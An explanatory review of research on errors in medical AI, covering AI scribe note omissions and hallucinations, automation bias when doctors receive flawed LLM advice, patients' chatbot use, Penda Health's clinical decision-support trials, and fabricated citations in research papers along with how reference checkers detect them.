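In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) had doctors assess the drafts from their own consultations. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They reported omissions, hallucinations, bias, and details from the conversation that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, and rated the seriousness of each problem from 0 to 5.

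By this measure, 94.7% of the notes had no significant errors (those rated 4 or 5), and the other 19 notes had at least one. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common problem, in 18% of notes, followed by hallucinations in 11.5%.

The same data could support a much less reassuring headline, because only 68% of the notes got full marks and nearly a third had at least one problem that a doctor rated above zero. That is close to the 31.3% in Fox and colleagues' study, and the shares of notes with omissions are also similar (18% against 15.4%). The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because the doctors compared each note with what they would have written themselves, usually a few hours after the visit, while Fox and colleagues used models to check each note against a transcript.

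The doctors' ratings probably missed some errors, because a doctor who had forgotten part of a conversation couldn't report that it was missing from the note. The doctors were also volunteers and early adopters who may have liked the technology, and most assessed fewer notes than they were asked to. On the other hand, the scribe dates from 2024, and newer ones may be better.

The supplier also provided data on how much doctors had edited 960 of the notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Leaving one in seven alone could be reasonable rather than careless, since two-thirds of the assessed drafts had full marks. But the 960 notes aren't the 356 that doctors assessed, so nobody can tell whether the unedited ones contained errors. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% of the words changed to 69.3%, and some of that variation may reflect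 writing style.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

One draft in Taylor and colleagues' study left out a patient's discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. To catch such an omission, the doctor has to remember the missing fact unprompted, perhaps after seeing ten more patients. Some scribes don't keep the audio, and even when there is a recording, listening to it takes up the time the scribe was supposed to save.

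In a *Federal Practitioner* article on The Hospitalist's website, Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, said that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the surrounding note "still reads coherently". The online readers in Park and colleagues' experiment missed 61% of omissions, which fits that view. But doctors may do better, since they know what a note on chest pain should contain. In Biro and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, reviewing doctors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

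That experiment is the best evidence here on doctors, but it doesn't show how they perform at the end of a busy clinic. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier test of five scribes, told *Federal Practitioner* that no current research examines the edited notes that go into patients' records. How often errors get past the doctor's review, the most important check in the process, is therefore unknown.

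A hospital might want a second AI model to check the notes instead. Fox and colleagues tested this in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one known fault. In 293 pairs, one note was missing a fact, and in 202 pairs, one note had something added or altered. AI judges then scored the notes against the transcript, and a good judge would give the faulty note the lower score.

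Eight kinds of judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at detecting added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 at detecting omissions, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers think that asking a model "Is anything missing?" works poorly because an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the question didn't solve the problem.

The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 36.9% of the notes that had one and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 180 of them have an omission, the share that doctors reported in Taylor and colleagues' study. At those rates, the judge would catch about 66 of the 180 and miss 114, and staff would also have to check about 51 complete notes.

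The researchers found that the judges need fresh calibration for each product, so real results would differ. The method also needs a transcript, and it can't find anything the doctor noticed but didn't say. It often fails when another part of the note still hints at the missing fact. For example, if the examination section leaves out a finding that the conclusion mentions, the judge may treat the finding as present.

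The strictness of the review also greatly affects how many omissions are counted. Fox and colleagues' strict panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact wasn't needed. Omissions therefore made up 23.1% of their findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits with human reviewers.

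### Compared with notes that people write

Doctors also forget and mishear things, so none of these results shows that scribes are worse than doctors. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a direct comparison by Reddy and colleagues (2026). Eleven scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

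The clinicians scored higher than the AI scribes in all five cases. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The medical reference service epocrates reports much smaller gaps in other cases, such as chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8). The scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or the speakers wore masks.

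These are quality scores rather than error rates, and they also cover qualities such as organisation and brevity. The scale may be unreliable. Fox and colleagues mention an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency department note barely correlated. Reddy and colleagues' contracts prevented them from reporting results for individual products, so a buyer can't tell whether any of the 11 products matched the clinicians.

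The comparison also differed from ordinary practice. It used unedited drafts, which a doctor is supposed to correct before signing, and the clinicians weren't writing in a working clinic, where they might have had less time. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall, with 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6. They scored better for thoroughness and organisation and slightly worse for accuracy. With only 18 pairs of notes, the trial can't outweigh Reddy and colleagues' study, but it suggests that the result depends on the conditions in which people write.

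Notes written by clinicians can be poor. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits to American veterans' clinics with the notes clinicians wrote afterwards. Most notes left something out. Only 31 accurately reflected the issues patients raised, and only 21 accurately reflected the issues clinicians raised.

Fox and colleagues' companion paper found even more problems in the clinician-written notes that accompany the British recordings with actors. All 53 notes that the researchers examined differed from the transcript in at least one important way, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note. The gap between this 100% and the 31.3% for scribes doesn't mean that doctors are three times worse, because the researchers checked the two sets of notes by different methods, and their own experiment showed how much that can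 matter. They say that their study of scribes has no human comparison.

According to Fox and colleagues, a scribe company's study applied the same test to AI and doctors' notes for the same visits and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. The company was evaluating its own product, and the 20% rate for doctors suggests that the test counted more than outright inventions. Even so, AI scribes probably invent more than doctors do, though doctors' notes are also far from perfect.

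### Time saved

Doctors adopt scribes mainly to spend less time on paperwork. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) studied more than 8,500 clinicians at five American academic medical centres. Clinicians who used a scribe spent 10% less time on documentation and 3% less time in the electronic record overall, according to Healthcare Dive. Primary care clinicians saved more, spending nearly 27 fewer minutes a day on documentation.

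The scribes didn't significantly reduce work outside normal hours. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians may spend some of the saved time on other work, such as answering patients' messages or checking documentation for accuracy. If so, clinicians spend part of the saved time on checking that the scribe's errors make necessary, though the study didn't measure how much.

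Reducing burnout may be a more important benefit of AI scribes than saving time. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with doctors' usual methods. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Tired doctors can make mistakes too, so a scribe that makes the work less exhausting might improve care even if its drafts need correcting. Nobody has yet measured the net effect on patients' health.

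### Relying on the signature

In Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency tested scribes before approving 20 suppliers. It gave each one the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes what they found:

| Problem in the notes | Suppliers, out of 20 |
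|---|---|
| Made-up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details of the patient's mental health missing in at least one test | 17 |

These are shares of suppliers, not notes, so they don't mean that 60% of Ontario's AI notes name the wrong drug. All the suppliers worked from the same recordings, and one unclear drug name could have caused many of the 12 suppliers' errors. But the test may also have made the products look better than they are. The suppliers produced their notes unobserved, so they could have run the recordings several times, although they had to declare that they hadn't edited the results.

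The agency approved the suppliers despite these errors because accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A supplier could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, defended the province by saying that practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Ontario had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but it didn't require the software it approved to make them confirm that they had.

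Britain relies on doctors in a similar way. The auditor had praised English guidance from 2025 that told health organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But under guidance from July 2026, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Fox and colleagues note that this classification depends on the clinician's review. Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use in the health service, none of them regulated as a medical device.

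Doctors may review notes less carefully as they get used to a tool that is usually right, which is a form of automation bias. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, which insures doctors against malpractice claims, has warned of this, according to Healthcare Dive. The doctor who signs a note is responsible for its errors, even if AI wrote it. No malpractice case over an AI scribe has become public, but such cases can take years to reach court.

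Ontario's auditor recommended that scribe software make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would remind them to look, but a doctor who has forgotten that the patient mentioned losing weight could read the whole note carefully and still not notice that the software left it out.

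## Medical advice that doctors and patients act on

A model's diagnosis is harder for a doctor to check than an AI scribe's note, because the doctor was present for the conversation in the note but usually doesn't know the diagnosis yet when asking for it. Researchers have tested how well doctors check such advice by planting errors in it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the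 six recommendations.

The doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had seen.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
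|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of the errors because they cover all six cases, including three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the other three. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had taken the course. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

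It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap could come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. But doctors don't always gain much from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

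An experiment with mammograms found a larger effect. Sánchez reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for rating mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were only categories with no explanation, so automation bias can occur without fluent writing.

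Both experiments probably used more wrong advice than a doctor would meet in practice. That could exaggerate the harm or make participants more suspicious than usual. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They couldn't reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is some reassurance against wholesale copying, but the test wouldn't detect a few copied bad diagnoses among thousands of notes.

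Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial from the group behind the Pakistani study, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Every doctor received some wrong advice, so it's unclear how much harm it still did despite the warnings.

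### Checking one model with another

A traffic light like this works only if its models recognise the error, and an error planted by a researcher may be easier to recognise than one a model made by itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested AI checking on errors that were not planted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into separate claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. When it flagged a claim as contradicting the guidelines, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which produced 1,920 final answers.

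They then checked all 606 initial flags by hand. Only 284 (47%) marked real errors. In 235 cases, the claim was consistent with the guideline and GPT-4.1-mini had misclassified it. The other 87 claims followed a different source or edition.

Most of the real errors were close to correct. A number might be slightly off, or an answer might describe a treatment as recommended when the guideline only advises doctors to consider it. A reader without the guideline open would have no reason to doubt either statement.

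The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge 906 of GPT-4.1-mini's decisions, and the two models agreed on 74.2%. This figure understates their agreement across the whole study, because two-thirds of the 906 were flagged claims, on which the models agreed 63% of the time. They agreed on 96% of the accepted claims, which were far more common in the study, so agreement across all the claims would be around 95%.

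The human audit found no real error in 149 of the 383 claims (39%) that both models rejected. GPT-5.4 was also an odd choice of judge because it had written the answers.

The audit found 15 distinct correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected and the rewrite then made wrong. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but they counted only errors that GPT-4.1-mini still flagged. A hospital doctor reviewed 100 claims the model had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. Two of the five gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of 170. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims, roughly one for every four answers. If so, GPT-4.1-mini missed more errors than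 it caught. The estimate is very uncertain because the doctor found only five errors (the interval runs from 95 to 963 wrong claims), but even the low end is nearly twice the 49 errors behind the 1.7% figure.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients usually know less medicine than the doctors in these trials, and they also have to work out what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National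 Health Service's.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without them.

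Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition, by model |
|---|---|
| The model receives the full description | 90.8% to 99.2% |
| The model talks to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the opening message had only some of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. The models also sometimes misread messages.

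The rest of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. The scoring probably widened the gap between models and people, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to match.

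In one scenario, a young man has a bleed around the brain, which is an emergency. Two participants gave GPT-4o his symptoms, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The second may not have known that this detail mattered, and had little reason to question the answer, because resting in a dark room is sensible for a migraine.

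The models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. But the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more knowledge alone wouldn't solve the problem. A newer model might do better if it asked about the missing symptoms. Developers would have to test that on people, because when Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, how often it identified conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how often real participants did.

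### A tool that comments on the clinician's own decision

The strongest evidence that AI advice can reduce mistakes comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their work instead of drafting a diagnosis for them. The clinician types notes, test orders, a diagnosis and a treatment into the patient's record, and the software sends the record to the model each time the clinician moves on from an important field. The model returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

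Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 clinicians whom Penda had randomly given AI Consult with 49 who worked without it. Of the 39,849 visits in the study, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 without knowing about the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, a difference of about 5.5 percentage points. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, a difference of about 7 points.

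OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and helped to analyse the results. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have come from the notes rather than the care. The notes probably don't explain all of it, since the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

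The difference in design could explain why this tool helped while the advice in Pakistan did harm. Suppose a model mistakes a heart attack for heartburn. If the model drafts the diagnosis, the doctor starts from heartburn and has to think of the alternative. If the doctor has already written "possible heart attack", the error changes the diagnosis only if the model's comment persuades the doctor. If the doctor also thinks it is heartburn, the tool shows a green tick, and the patient is no worse off than without the tool unless the tick stops the doctor from thinking again.

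Raters found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. The colours are informative, but a clinician who treated green as approval would miss many errors.

No trial described here compares the two designs directly. The Pakistani researchers also planted errors, while Penda's clinicians saw GPT-4o's unaltered output, which was usually sound. A drafting tool that gave equally good advice might also have reduced errors.

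Penda also had to persuade clinicians to pay attention to the tool's warnings. At first, clinicians with the tool left about as many red warnings unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the software recorded warnings but didn't show them. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group.

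### Whether patients were better off

A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her spot a child's heart problem. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

Such cases haven't yet produced a measurable overall benefit for patients. Korom and colleagues found that 3.8% of patients who answered a follow-up call in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the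 other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

Reviewers of 2,000 visits again found better records among clinicians with the tool, who had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in mistakes may hardly change how many are still ill two weeks later.

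The trial also suggests that clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. An expert panel rated 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those the clinician had followed it only partly or not at all.

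An earlier safety review of Penda's AI, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), was less favourable. It covered 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to request the model's feedback. Doctors on the review panel found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Penda's own staff had audited 100 cases from the same version and found none. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two groups probably judged harm differently. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the reviewed visits, so much of the advice may have had no effect.

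### A death after warnings

During Korom and colleagues' study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit to a clinician who had AI Consult. The model had issued several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red warnings didn't always appear on the screen and Penda didn't yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the clinician ignored the warnings or never saw them. Korom and colleagues judged the death potentially preventable, but this doesn't show that oxygen would have saved the child.

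A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died, after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. The model had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the study's design kept its warnings hidden. In both cases, the model's advice was apparently right but didn't reach the patient, so neither is an example of a convincing error causing harm.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. In three of those seven, the model failed to prevent a mistake. For example, it didn't suggest a safer alternative when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, so the clinician would have had no warning.

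Korom and colleagues found no report in which the model's advice had created a new risk. In the later trial, reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues say their trial was too small to detect rare harms, and comparing events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. The safety reports also depend on someone suspecting that care went wrong. If a clinician followed a wrong but convincing suggestion and the patient recovered slowly or went elsewhere, there may have been no report.

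## Invented references in research papers

Medical guidelines rest on research papers, some of which now cite studies that don't exist. 林 (2026) interviewed Maxim Topaz, a Columbia researcher who studies AI in nursing, for the Chinese newspaper article *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had nearly published such a citation himself after using a chatbot to polish a journal commentary. He knew that chatbots make things up and checked every reference, but the journal's editor still found an invented one. Topaz then decided to count how many such references get into print.

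Invented references, like the invented court cases, are existence errors, which are easier to count than most errors in AI text. The counts still differ widely because researchers use different units and methods.

### Medical journals and beyond

Topaz and colleagues (2026) published their audit of about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet*. Badalova and Mayr (2026) describe the method in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references that had either a DOI (a permanent code registered for a publication) or a number from PubMed, an index of medical research. They called a reference fabricated if its details didn't match the record for that DOI or PubMed number and its title didn't appear in the main scholarly databases.

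About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 had a fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Over the whole period, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports from the same audit that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than the share of papers affected (one in 277, or 36 per 10,000) because some papers have several fabricated references. One paper in a cancer journal had 18 among the 30 references that the team checked.

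Review articles, which guideline writers rely on, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

These figures are probably too low, because the audit skipped references without an identifier, and models often invent references that lack one. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of its flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. The audit also couldn't establish what caused the fabrications. Some may come from paper mills, which sell authorship of papers, or from deliberate fraud.

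In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 111 million references from four collections to measure how much the share of untraceable titles had grown since language models became popular. Some titles have always been untraceable because software misreads them or databases don't list them, so the researchers treated the earlier share as normal and counted only the excess as hallucinations. They didn't try to identify individual fakes.

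| Collection | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

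Topaz's team found a much lower rate than Zhao and colleagues, even though both used PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the 51.3 that Topaz's team found in the last quarter of 2025. References without identifiers probably explain much of the gap. But Zhao and colleagues' method would also count any other change that made titles harder to trace, such as a shift in the kinds of sources people cite.

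*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a check by journalists at *Nature* of a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, all from five large publishers. Software from the company Grounded AI ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists looked up the references in the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 were fine, and 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference. The sample probably contained more than 65, because the journalists didn't check the less suspicious papers. It is harder to say whether the five publishers are typical, since smaller ones have less money for checking.

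### Computer science conferences

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology, including their workshops. Their software flagged 2,950 papers that cited at least one title it couldn't match. The researchers then searched for those titles by hand and confirmed an invented reference in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged. Twenty of the 295 came from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%).

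They moved on to the next paper as soon as they found one invented reference, so they have no total for invented references. They also concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, so they would have missed many invented references that cited other sources.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own software, RefChecker, to check references in papers from four machine learning and computer security conferences. They counted only references that had substantially wrong author lists or cited works that didn't exist, and ignored wrong years or venues. Usually less than 1% of references failed this check, but about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references.

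The two figures are compatible. If 100 papers have 50 references each and five of the papers contain two invented references each, 5% of the papers are affected but only 0.2% of the references are invented.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most came from one 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers contained invented references. Most of the suspicious-looking references cited real works but had ordinary mistakes in the details.

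### A hundred invented citations at NeurIPS

The best-known case comes from NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading machine-learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and invented references, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented citations in 53 papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper, and the conference had told them to flag hallucinations.

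Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault:

| Type | Citations | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly fabricated | 66 | Authors, title and publication details match no real work |
| Partly corrupted | 27 | Real and invented details appear together |
| Wrong identifier | 4 | The link works but leads to a different paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | The author is "Firstname Lastname" |
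| Plausible title | 1 | The title suits the author and subject, but no such work exists |

The split between 66 and 27 is approximate because Ansari sorted the citations alone, using GPTZero's notes, and many fit more than one type. For 63 of the 100, the second most obvious fault was a plausible but invented title.

One of the partly corrupted citations appeared in a paper on control theory. Field by field, GPTZero found the following:

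| Field | In the citation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Mario Paolone, Trevor Gaunt and seven others | They wrote a real paper together |
| Title | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" | Wrong |
| Journal | *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* | Wrong |
| Volume and pages | 35(5), 3627–3635 | Wrong |
| Year | 2020 | Correct for the real paper |

One citation credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a paper called "DeepFM" at a 2015 conference. The title is real, but the paper Kingma and Ba published at that conference was a different one. An engineer might recognise the names and not check further. A quick search for any one of these details would not reveal the error.

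"Firstname Lastname", on the other hand, wouldn't look plausible to anyone who read the entry. The reviewers evidently hadn't read those reference lists closely, so the fakes can't have got through only because they were convincing. GPTZero also listed only one or two invented citations in 49 of the 53 papers, so there were few to notice.

One of the fake citations appears in both a NeurIPS paper and an earlier preprint. The two are probably versions of one paper, since both are titled "NFL-BA" and concern near-field light bundle adjustment, a technique for mapping a scene with a moving camera. Ansari suggests that the citation recurs because a model picked it up from its training data, but the authors may have reused their own reference list.

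GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has hired it to check submissions, and the company claims that its checker is more than 99% accurate (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). However, GPTZero's staff reviewed every flagged citation, and the company published all 100 with its reasons, so anyone can check them. Its count may even be low, since its 53 papers are 1.1% of those it scanned, while Russinovich and colleagues found two or more likely invented references in about 5% of that year's NeurIPS papers.

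### How a checker resolves a reference

A reference checker extracts the reference list from a file and splits each entry into parts such as authors, title and year. If an entry has a DOI, the software looks up the title registered under it and compares that with the cited title. If there is no DOI, or the titles differ, it searches scholarly databases for the cited title. Some checkers then compare the authors too.

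Titles rarely match letter for letter, so the software has to decide how close is close enough. A common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. Suppose a paper cites "Sleep and memory in older adults", and the nearest title in the database is "Sleep and memory in older rats". The change takes four edits, and the longer title has 32 characters:

```
similarity = 1 − 4/32 = 87.5%
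```

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, accepts a cited title as a match if it is at least 85% similar to a title in the database. By this test alone, the study of rats would pass as the study of adults, so İlter also requires every important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the database title. Sakai and colleagues set their threshold at 90%, which would reject that match but also more real titles with misprints.

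İlter adopted these precautions after a serious mistake. In January 2026, the first version of the paper reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November, İlter withdrew that figure. The software had read the references from PDF files, which sometimes lose the spaces between words. Where a DOI ran into the text after it, the software treated the whole string as one code, found nothing, and labelled the reference a hallucination. It also mistook fragments of tables for references.

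İlter then repeated the audit using the source files for the papers' PDFs. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. The first audit had flagged 939 supposed references, but none of the 13. It had extracted no references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which attach a real work's subject to invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine had the real work's correct arXiv number, so a checker that only followed the number would have found the right paper and missed the false details. Automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found most of them by reading the entries.

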